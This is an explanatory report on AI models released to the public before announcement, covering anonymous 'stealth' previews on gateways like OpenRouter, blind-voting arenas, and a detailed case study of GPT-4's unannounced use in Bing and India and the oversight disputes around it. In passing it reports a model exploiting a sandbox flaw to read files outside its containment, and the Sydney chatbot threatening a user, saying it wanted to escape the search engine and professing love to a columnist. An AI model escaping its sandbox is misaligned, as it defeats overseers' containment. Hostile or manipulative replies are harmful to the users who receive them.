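# AI models released through other companies' products before they are announced: disclosure and accountability

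## How a model reaches the public before it is announced

A company that trains an AI model usually announces it on or near the day people can start using it, but sometimes the public has already been using it for days or weeks. People may have used it inside another company's search engine or coding assistant, picked it under a codename from a catalogue of hundreds of models, or voted for it on a website that hides the models' names. Microsoft's Bing search engine ran OpenAI's GPT-4 for some weeks in early 2023 before OpenAI announced it, and the practice has since spread. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counts 20 anonymous releases by nine companies in 2025 and 2026. The count is based on public platform records and archived web pages, so it misses any model that left no trace there.

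Developers (the companies that train the models) have practical reasons to release models this way. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* explains that they can get feedback from people who aren't swayed by the brand, and can fix faults before putting their name to the model. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), adds publicity as a motive, because programmers abroad who would never try a little-known Chinese firm's model will click on a free one with a mysterious name.

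### Models, versions and products

A *model* is a trained system made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. A *model version* is one fixed state of a model, with its own weights and settings. A *product* is what people open and pay for, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant. A company can change the model version in its product without changing the name users see.

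A model's name does not always identify one fixed model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, TestingCatalog (2025) listed five identifiers that programmers could use to call it. Two ended in a date, which pins a fixed version, while another ended in "chat-latest", a label that OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time. One model can also have two names. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model. In the next generation, anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A customer can also ask for one model and get an answer from another. Anthropic warns on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that many questions about cybersecurity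 and biology go to less capable models when its safeguards flag them.

Comparing a test version with the launched model means comparing settings as well as weights. Xi found that Polaris Alpha, an anonymous model that turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could take in 262,144 tokens at once (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI gave the launched model a limit of 400,000, so people who tested Polaris Alpha had used something close to GPT-5.1 in a different configuration.

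### What an announcement brings

A named release comes with an identified developer, terms of use, a price and some account of safety. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a summary of the training data, the main results of its safety tests and a link to its usage policy. It also linked to the *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and known risks (some companies call it a model card). System cards are long, and the one for Claude Opus 5 has sections on training data, outside testing and the developer's own risk assessment, according to its table of contents. Axios reported that Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

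Outsiders can check a published document about a model and complain about it, but an anonymous model comes with no such document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compared that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how open and verifiable they were. Developers also correct their own documents, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it amended the same card because the summary gave one risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low".

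OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, listed Crouton Alpha in its *Stealth* catalogue on 3 November 2026. The entry describes what the model does well and gives the length of text it can handle and its price of zero. According to the entry, the provider may keep prompts and answers but does not train on them. It does not name the developer or mention safety tests.

### The usual order, and where an early release changes it

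After training a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then decides internally whether to release it to users, a step called the *release review*. Under one safety framework, as summarised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the developer compares the measured risk with fixed tiers, checks whether its safeguards are strong enough for the tier, leaves a margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Approval can come with conditions. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the stronger of two new models, under a stricter safety standard than it applied to Claude Sonnet 4.

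Access then widens in steps. OpenAI followed the standard order when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the model, opened it to a limited set of organisations, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers "in the coming days". Many launches instead give partners private access before the announcement. Either way, the public knows the model's name and can read about it by the time it can use the model.

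In an early release, the public uses a model before it is announced, and sometimes before earlier steps such as training are finished. Outsiders can rarely tell which steps remain. Xi records that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, later described Hunter Alpha as "an early anonymous version" of its MiMo-V2-Pro, so the public was probably using a model that Xiaomi had not finished. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, which users of its anonymous models accept, permits providers to train on what people type if the model's listing discloses it. When a provider does this, some of the training happens after the public has used the model, and a release review that approved the preview cannot have examined the version that resulted.

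### Three routes to the public

In a *partner product*, people use the developer's model under another company's brand, as Bing's users did with GPT-4. The partner has a contract with the developer and decides what to tell its own customers. Coding tools now also offer models identified only by a codename. In September 2026 OpenCode, a coding agent, added an anonymous model called Union Alpha to its Zen service, free for a limited time, according to *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. OpenCode told users that the provider neither kept their data nor trained on it. Programmers had to take OpenCode's word for this because they had no way to ask the provider.

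A *model gateway* is a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models through one interface. Vercel's *OpenRouter* documentation explains that a programmer can reach hundreds of models with a single OpenRouter key. Trying a new one takes little more than changing the model's name in the code, so a codenamed model can be in use on real software within hours of its listing. Platforms call such a model a "stealth model". An *anonymous preview* is the period when the public can use the model while its developer stays unnamed, and the *reveal* is when the developer or platform gives the real name. The 凤凰网 feature lists several stealth models on OpenRouter in 2026: Pony Alpha in February (an early version of GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai), Hunter Alpha in March, and Elephant Alpha in April (from the Ant group's Inclusion AI). Z.ai previewed another, Ox Alpha, in August.

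On a *blind-voting arena*, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The best-known site, Arena, shows the names after the vote, but an unreleased model may appear only under a codename, according to the site's *FAQ*. Arena's published policy is to keep such a model running until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, then give the developer the results privately and remove the model. Other arenas publish the scores of unclaimed models. In April 2026 an unattributed video generator called HappyHorse reached the top of the Video Arena run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. Alibaba claimed it a few days later.

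### What users may not know

A company can withhold who made a model, which version it is, or which existing model is behind a brand name, and it can withhold one of these while disclosing the others. Anonymous previews leave out the maker's name and usually the version. With Bing, Microsoft said that OpenAI had made the model but did not disclose which model it was.

When the maker of an anonymous model is revealed, the exact version often remains unclear. OpenRouter now labels Pony Alpha an early test version of GLM-5, so users can tell that Z.ai made it, but not whether the safety results Z.ai reports for GLM-5 apply to the weights that were running in February.

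The third gap concerns the *base model*, the existing model on which a company builds one that it sells under its own name. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, launched Composer 2 as its own new model. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, and trained it further on data that was mostly code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this training. The launch materials did not mention Kimi. "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base," Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said afterwards (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*). Moonshot had no complaint, since Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. But Cursor's customers had not been told, and some of them would have wanted to know which company's model was processing their code and what behaviour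 it retained from its original training.

These gaps affect businesses sooner than hobbyists. Developers quoted by 凤凰网 said that a company's compliance staff must approve a model before anyone uses it on internal code, and that an anonymous model may be gone by the time approval arrives.

### Public previews and confidential testing

Developers also give selected people early access to unannounced models. Some customers got early access to Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and ran their own tests on it. Safety testers get early access too. One outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the system card.

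Such testers know whose model they are using and have someone to report to. A public preview is open to anyone, and most people use it to get work done. A user who runs into something alarming may not know which company to write to. OpenRouter's licence also forbids users to spread confidential technical information about a stealth model's performance. It is unclear whether that includes benchmark scores, which users of Union Alpha posted within about a day.

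The line between testing a model and releasing it is not sharp. Arena calls its work with unreleased models community testing, and developers do receive the votes as test results, but anyone with a browser can take part. The distinction matters legally. For example, California's law on the most advanced models does not count sharing a model as deployment if the developer does so mainly to develop or evaluate it.

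### Who knows, who tested, who holds the data, who can withdraw

Accountability for an unannounced model depends partly on who knows what the model is, which varies by release route. In an anonymous preview, the developer and the platform know, but users see only a codename. OpenRouter's terms allow it to withhold a provider's name from users at the provider's request. Nothing obliges the developer to claim the model later, and Xi found one that had gone unclaimed for more than eight months.

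Without a system card for an unannounced model, nobody outside the developer can tell whether it ran every test it would run before a named launch or very few. OpenRouter says it routes requests and is neither the developer nor the owner of these models. Users do a lot of testing, but mostly to see whether the model can write code.

OpenRouter's licence gives users free access to anonymous models in exchange for their content. Where a listing discloses that this content is used for training, the provider receives and keeps the full text, with a scrambled identifier in place of the user's name. Arena also passes conversations from its tests of unreleased models to the developers, after software has removed personal details. Users of an anonymous model cannot tell which company has received their text or which country's servers it has gone to. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin,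 2026) raised this problem about Ox Alpha. Platforms can also disagree on the terms, as OpenRouter and OpenCode did over whether Ox Alpha's provider kept prompts.

Last, someone has to be able to switch the model off. On OpenRouter, either the provider or OpenRouter itself can have a stealth model removed at any time, with or without notice to users. In a partner product, the partner can drop the feature and the developer can cut off the supply. This works only while the model stays on servers that these companies control. Three days after outside analysts had traced Ox Alpha to Z.ai's GLM family, Z.ai confirmed that it was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash and, as NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reported, put the weights online for anyone to download, so nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

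## GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 to 2023

Bing used GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it, and some people in India had apparently used the model earlier still. This is the best documented case of an early release through a partner's product. Microsoft and OpenAI have commented on it, former OpenAI directors and employees have given their versions, and some of the people involved testified under oath in 2026. Microsoft has confirmed the five weeks, but the evidence about what happened in India, and about who at OpenAI knew, comes largely from former insiders' recollections and journalists' accounts of private documents.

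### A chatbot called Sydney

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney in Bing for some time before ChatGPT existed. In February 2023 a spokesperson called it a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company began testing in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, then head of Microsoft's advertising and web services, gave a shorter timeline, writing on Twitter, according to Semafor, that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining".

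On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. Mollman (2023) reproduced the exchange in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. By Gupta's account, the bot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot answered that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another forum user asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied could not tell whether the post was about Bing.

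Mollman could not independently confirm that the bot wrote those words, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes Gupta swearing at the bot and growing more aggressive. But the post is dated eleven weeks before the new Bing launched, when nobody had a reason to make it resemble conversations that had not yet happened.

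The thread went unnoticed outside the forum until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping firm Nomic, found it. Schmidt thought that Microsoft had tried the bot in Indonesia as well. Parakhin, who had said there was "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. A public trial reveals faults only if complaints reach the people running it, and here they went to support staff who did not know about the trial.

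### Five weeks without a name

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched the new Bing. Microsoft wrote in its launch post that Bing ran on a "next-generation OpenAI large language model", more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. It gave the name Prometheus to the techniques it had built around OpenAI's model. Anyone could try sample queries or join a waiting list for the full version, which Microsoft planned to extend to millions of people within weeks. Microsoft also mentioned working with OpenAI on misinformation, harmful content and data protection, but the post included no test results. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote separately that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together.

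Within days, a two-hour conversation with the chatbot left Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune on 18 February. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told Roose it wanted to escape the search engine, and said it loved him.

Microsoft cut conversations to five replies, then began to relax the limit. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce answers in a tone "that we did not intend". Bing now declined to continue when users asked about its feelings or Sydney.

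Microsoft's executives defended the decision to launch. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president responsible for consumer marketing, as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." This defence has some merit, since few paid testers would argue with a search engine for two hours. But Microsoft had already made a version of the bot available to users in India, and at least one user had already encountered the behaviour that caused surprise in February.

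OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March. That afternoon Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire noted that people had largely assumed this, but Microsoft had never confirmed it. "Early version" leaves open whether OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes the model that argued with Roose.

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Business Standard relayed the report in *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. If the report is right, OpenAI had doubts about the release, but Microsoft decided the date.

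### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure meant for this situation, which Microsoft (2023) described in an October 2023 paper for the British government ahead of a summit on AI safety. The companies had jointly defined "capability thresholds", levels of ability that trigger a review. A joint Deployment Safety Board had to review any model that reached one before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would ordinarily include the use of OpenAI's model in a Microsoft product such as Bing.

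For each review, teams at the companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The documents also covered evaluations by outsiders and attacks by testers trying to make the model misbehave, where the teams thought it appropriate. Each review also looked at what the model could do, since a new model may have abilities that its developer has not yet found. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product, where it could add filters and other safeguards and test whether they worked.

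The safety board's job was to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. It evidently ruled on parts of a model too, because one of the disputes described below concerns three additions to GPT-4 that needed its approval. Microsoft's description of the board omits the thresholds, the members' names and the consequences for a company that went ahead without seeking its approval.

The same paper presents Bing as an example of the system at work. Microsoft wrote that experts had worked with OpenAI to test GPT-4, and that a second group had put the Bing application through many rounds of attack before the limited preview. The paper lists a cap on conversation length among the steps taken to manage risk, but the list does not show that Microsoft introduced the five-reply limit only after the public had seen the chatbot go wrong.

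Microsoft's paper dates the start of the joint board's processes to 2021. In 2024 Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, said that "a predecessor" to the safety board had approved the GPT-4 technology released in early 2023. Both statements can be true if the processes existed before the board took its final form. Either way, Microsoft's dates imply that some joint review was in place throughout 2022, when the disputed test in India took place.

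### What OpenAI's directors say they were told

The Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models, was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which governed the non-profit that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he returned within days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024, saying that he had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, also reported OpenAI's response. The company said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter, and pointed to an independent review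 which had concluded that concerns about product safety did not drive the dismissal. This response concerns the directors' motives and leaves open whether the information they received was accurate.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book on OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. It recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned the safety board had approved only one. According to the summary, Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

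Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on internal memos and interviews with more than a hundred people, including Altman, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says they found that OpenAI had advised against the test in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

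Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, which complicates the charge against Altman. If he did not yet know about the test when the directors met, he was not concealing it by staying silent. But someone close to the company knew enough to tell McCauley straight after the meeting, and OpenAI could hardly have advised against the test if nobody there had heard of it. Perhaps staff knew and senior management did not, or management learned of the test between its start and the meeting. The published accounts do not establish whether Altman knew by then.

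Hagey's book and the New Yorker investigation both report that the directors did not hear about India from Altman. Both probably relied on some of the same former directors, so they corroborate each other less than they appear to. The claim about the three enhancements is more specific, and the safety board's records would quickly prove or disprove it if either company released them.

### Which model ran in India

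Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, first made the missing approval public that June in an interview with The New York Times. He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. The board supposedly learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

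All of this was second-hand, and Shaw denied it. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 "or any OpenAI models". Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after review and approval. His denial made the allegation look weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described it as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and reported that Microsoft said it had not happened. Platformer also suggested that former staff offered so little detail because OpenAI had made them sign agreements that restricted what they could say.

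The denial was wrong. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article of April 2026, which would mean that Microsoft let a false statement stand for almost two years. However, the report is brief and second-hand, and Microsoft may have corrected itself sooner. Until it did, anyone who judged Kokotajlo's credibility by the denial would have been misled.

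Microsoft has given three descriptions of what it ran in India. In February 2023 it referred to "earlier models", in June 2024 it denied using any OpenAI model, and later it conceded that it had used GPT-4. The first and last descriptions can both be true because Sydney was the name of a chat feature, and Microsoft could change the model behind it. The trial began in late 2020, so it must have started with a model older than GPT-4. By Microsoft's account, OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, which would be consistent with a switch later that year. The February statement would then have accurately described how the trial began but omitted how it ended. The June 2024 statement contradicts the later concession.

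It is not known whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 in November 2022. The timing makes it possible, and the bot's hostility resembled what Roose and others encountered three months later. But Microsoft may have given successive models similar instructions or trained them on similar conversations, and either could explain the resemblance. Only Microsoft's records would show which model answered Gupta and how many people in India used GPT-4 without knowing it.

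Microsoft's reversal also affects Kokotajlo's other claim, that the test went ahead without approval. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed GPT-4 was in use, but does not report that it admitted skipping the review. Shaw's defence in 2024, however, depended on there being no OpenAI model in India, and so nothing for the safety board to approve. The confirmation undermines that defence, and the only approval Shaw mentioned was for the release in early 2023, so Microsoft's account includes no approval for 2022. Kokotajlo, Hagey and the New Yorker each say Microsoft went ahead without one, so the allegation is probably true, though no public document proves it.

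### Testimony in 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. Witnesses included several people who had seen OpenAI's safety procedures from the inside.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most relevant testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked under oath whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". This episode was separate from the India test, but it concerns the same kind of safeguard, and Murati had direct knowledge of it. Murati was not simply Altman's adversary. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports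 that Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of the dismissal. Murati has since founded a competing company.

Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so the jury had reason to weigh her testimony with care. Her account matches Toner's statement two years earlier that OpenAI gave its directors no warning of ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another director who voted to remove Altman, said he had been thinking about concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.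 His concerns would therefore date to late 2022, the period of the India test, although the reported testimony does not connect the two.

The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to *Litigators of the Week* (2026), The American Lawyer's profile of the winning lawyers. It therefore made no finding about whether Altman had misled the directors. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

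### Who could have known, and when

Users, directors and regulators had different information at each stage. The table leaves out what people may have guessed, which was a lot by February 2023.

| Date | Users and the public | OpenAI's directors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Gupta's complaint was on a public forum, with nothing to show which model had answered | By Hagey's and the New Yorker's accounts, Altman did not tell them about India. McCauley heard informally, on a date not made public | The same forum post |
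| 7 February 2023 | OpenAI had made Bing's model, which was stronger than ChatGPT | By Hagey's account, Altman had told them that three GPT-4 enhancements had approval | The launch post |
| Late February 2023 | Microsoft had tested Sydney in India, on "earlier models" | The same news reports, with the power to ask Altman for more | The same news reports |
| 14 March 2023 | Bing had run an early GPT-4 since its launch | The same | The same |
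| October 2023 | A joint safety board existed and had reviewed GPT-4 | Directors were losing trust in Altman, and dismissed him the next month | Britain had Microsoft's written account of the board |
| June 2024 | A former employee alleged an unapproved GPT-4 test, and Microsoft denied it | Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman had left | The allegation and the denial |
| April 2026 | Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, as it had confirmed by then | The same | The same |

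Users in India were in the worst position. They could see that they were talking to an experimental chatbot, but they could not have learned that it might be running the most advanced model in the world, months before its developer announced it. Users of the launched Bing knew that it ran a new, unnamed OpenAI model, so they could have avoided it, and they had a company to complain to.

After Schmidt's discovery, any of the directors could have asked Altman which model Microsoft had run in India, and could have asked to see the safety board's decisions on GPT-4. Whether they did so before the autumn of 2023 is not public. Toner, however, complained that the answers they got were unreliable. A director who can reach the safety board only through the chief executive has to go around him to check what he says, and McCauley seems to have learned about India in roughly that way.

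Regulators depended on what the companies chose to publish. In a paper to the British government in October 2023, Microsoft stated that it had used the joint review for GPT-4. It did not mention the test in India when describing either the board or Bing's launch. An official who read the paper would have concluded that the procedure had worked for GPT-4 throughout, and no public information at the time contradicted this.

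### A rule, a person or a contract

No law governed the safety review. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up their procedure "well ahead of regulation", and critics at the time called for legislation. Semafor cites one of them, the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who argued that it was hopeless to expect companies to make costly sacrifices that no law required.

On a natural reading, the companies' own rule covered the India trial, because members of the public were using the model inside another company's product, which is a downstream deployment. Microsoft could argue that a limited trial is a test and not a release, or that the early GPT-4 had not reached the thresholds. The second argument would be awkward, given that the same model family went through review a few months later. The first is more serious, because the published wording sets no number of users at which a test becomes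 a deployment. If the two companies had not agreed on a number, the rule itself was at fault.

Someone at Microsoft decided to put GPT-4 into the Indian trial, and no published account names that person. Parakhin's team missed the complaints. If Toner and Hagey are right, Altman gave the directors false information about what the safety board had approved. That would be serious even without the Indian trial, because the directors were supposed to be the check on the company's safety decisions.

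Outsiders know least about the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI reportedly advised against the India test and warned against the Bing launch, but both went ahead. Kokotajlo says that the safety board learned of the unapproved test and did nothing. OpenAI may have had no right to stop Microsoft from using a model it had already handed over, in which case the joint approval depended on Microsoft's willingness to wait for it. Or OpenAI may have had the right but not wanted to use it against the investor whose money and computers it relied on. The remedy in the first case would be a clause letting the developer cut off the model, and in the second, a decision-maker independent of both companies. The contract would show which it was, and would also help determine who owed what to a user harmed by the trial.

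## Anonymous previews on model gateways

People who try an anonymous preview on a model gateway don't know which company made the model, whereas people who tried the new Bing in February 2023 knew that its model came from OpenAI. OpenRouter announced Quasar Alpha as its "first-ever" model of this kind in *“Stealth” model*, and now runs such previews through an ongoing Stealth Program that has its own licence.

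### From application to reveal

A company that wants to sell access to its models through OpenRouter first fills out an application form. It then sets up an address on its own servers where OpenRouter can fetch a list of its models, with the price, features and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Integration*, when OpenRouter's software finds a new model on the list, it runs baseline tests and makes the model live once the tests pass and the price is in place. The company can set one switch to keep a model hidden before its announcement and another to make a model free.

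The guide is for ordinary providers and does not mention the Stealth Program, so it does not explain what OpenRouter asks of a company before agreeing to hide its name. It also does not explain what the baseline tests cover. OpenRouter then measures speed, uptime, accuracy on benchmarks and success in using tools, but not safety.

The codename usually ends in "Alpha". *What Are Stealth Models?*, from the programming-tools company GitKraken, used that convention to search for old previews. The model's page shows the word "Stealth" and a generic icon in place of the developer's name.

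Users pay nothing, and OpenRouter forwards their requests to the developer's servers. When several companies offer the same well-known model through OpenRouter, it can switch to another provider if one fails. Ox Alpha had a single provider, so OpenRouter had no fallback, and every prompt went to the same undisclosed company.

Coding tools also put these models in their own menus. When the coding assistant Kilo offered Pony Alpha in February 2026, it told users that it could not name the lab and that the provider would log their prompts. Such tools also have to keep the provider's identity from leaking. Another assistant, Roo Code, described in *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* how it replaced the provider's raw error messages with standard ones, because the originals could have identified the company.

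The developer and OpenRouter decide together how long the preview lasts. After a model's identity is revealed, OpenRouter keeps the old page and adds a notice. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) now describes the model as "an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Pro" and directs visitors to the official release.

GitKraken counted 19 stealth models on OpenRouter after the Ox Alpha reveal and wrote that eight had never been identified. The count of eight is rough, because GitKraken's list of reveals has 12 codenames, which would leave seven. The list also omits Quasar, Optimus and Owl, whose makers are known. If those three were counted as unidentified, only four or five models remain unidentified.

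### What users agree to

OpenRouter added a reference to a Stealth Program licence to its general terms in July 2026, according to *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anyone who uses a stealth model accepts the licence, which OpenRouter updated on 14 September.

The first term users accept lets OpenRouter withhold "the name or origin" of a provider that asks it to. On a natural reading, "origin" includes the country, so users have no contractual right to know whether their prompts are going to servers in China, France or the United States.

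Users also accept that OpenRouter may collect their prompts and the model's answers and share both with the provider. A line in the model's listing determines what the provider may then do with them. If it says they will be used for training, the provider logs everything in full and keeps it for that purpose. Otherwise, the licence adds little. It sets no limit on how long a provider may keep prompts and gives users no way to delete them. Listings like Ox Alpha's refer readers to the licence for "all other use", but the licence contains no list of other uses. A user could argue that a provider that does not train on prompts may only answer them, since the one permission it can receive is for improving the model, but the licence does not say so explicitly.

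In exchange for free access, users grant OpenRouter a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable licence to store, use and distribute their content to run and improve its service. If a model's listing discloses training, OpenRouter may pass the content to the model's provider, which may use it only to train, evaluate and improve that model. Users who learn, when the provider is named, that their content went to a company they distrust cannot withdraw permission.

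Users also grant all this on behalf of their employer and customers, and promise that they have every consent needed. A freelance programmer who runs a stealth model on a client's code has therefore promised that the client agreed to share it with a company neither of them can name. Another clause may prohibit this work, because it forbids using a stealth model on behalf of a third party unless the licence expressly allows it.

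OpenRouter sends the provider a *hashed identifier* instead of the user's account name. This is a string computed from the original that is hard to reverse. OpenRouter also promises to forbid providers by contract from trying to identify users, but a provider may still be able to do so. If the identifier stays the same between requests, as such identifiers usually do, the provider can link everything one user has sent. The licence states that any personal data in a prompt goes to the provider. Source code often contains its author's name and email address, and a company's internal files tend to mention the company. Only OpenRouter could enforce the ban on re-identification, since users are not party to that contract and don't know whom it binds.

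The licence bars users from submitting health or financial information, data about children, or anything else that the law treats as sensitive. It also bars any data "subject to safeguarding" under the law. In Europe that could arguably include ordinary personal data, although the licence elsewhere assumes that people will submit some. The ban is harder to obey when using a coding agent, a program that opens files by itself and sends their contents to the model. If a test file contained real customers' bank details, the user would be in breach and might never notice.

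The licence bans users from publishing confidential performance information and doesn't define "confidential", but other clauses restrict safety testing more. Users may not circumvent the model's filters or safety features, which testers looking for dangerous behaviour try to do, and the licence has no exception for research. OpenRouter can suspend a user for a suspected breach or simply because the provider asks, so a tester could lose access at the request of a company whose name they don't know.

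### Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on Thursday 20 August 2026, and the coding agent OpenCode added it the same day. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, promoted the model for long programming jobs and work that combines text with images. It had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, reported that it also accepted video but not audio. OpenRouter told users by email that free access would run until Monday 24 August, while OpenCode promised a week of free access.

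OpenCode advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day for Ox Alpha. For comparison, Hunter Alpha, one of the most talked-about previews of the spring, had processed about 160 billion tokens in its first few days, according to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. Ox Alpha's owner evidently had a great deal of computing to give away.

The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that Ox Alpha rose to the top of OpenRouter's charts with more than double the use of DeepSeek's models, and that Bloomberg called it the biggest launch in the marketplace's history. Much of the traffic came from agents. OpenRouter's page at one point showed a coding agent called omp in first place, ahead of Hermes Agent, which keeps a memory of its users across sessions, and Anthropic's Claude Code. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company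 Stripe, which was in the process of buying OpenRouter, called the model "very impressive".

The first test results overstated Ox Alpha's performance. Ben Davis, a developer, ran it on 10 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and scored it above 80%, against 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Davis warned that such a small sample could mislead. Riley reported that on the full set, Ox Alpha performed about as well as a mid-range setting of GPT-5.6-sol, and 凤凰网 reported a score of about 63% in a later, larger community test. Serafim Batzoglou, a researcher who tried it on a test of abstract reasoning, needed 551 requests to get 87 answers that could be scored. The rest included empty replies and errors, and Batzoglou could not tell whether the model or the connection through OpenRouter was at fault, because outside testers of a stealth model see only the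 two together.

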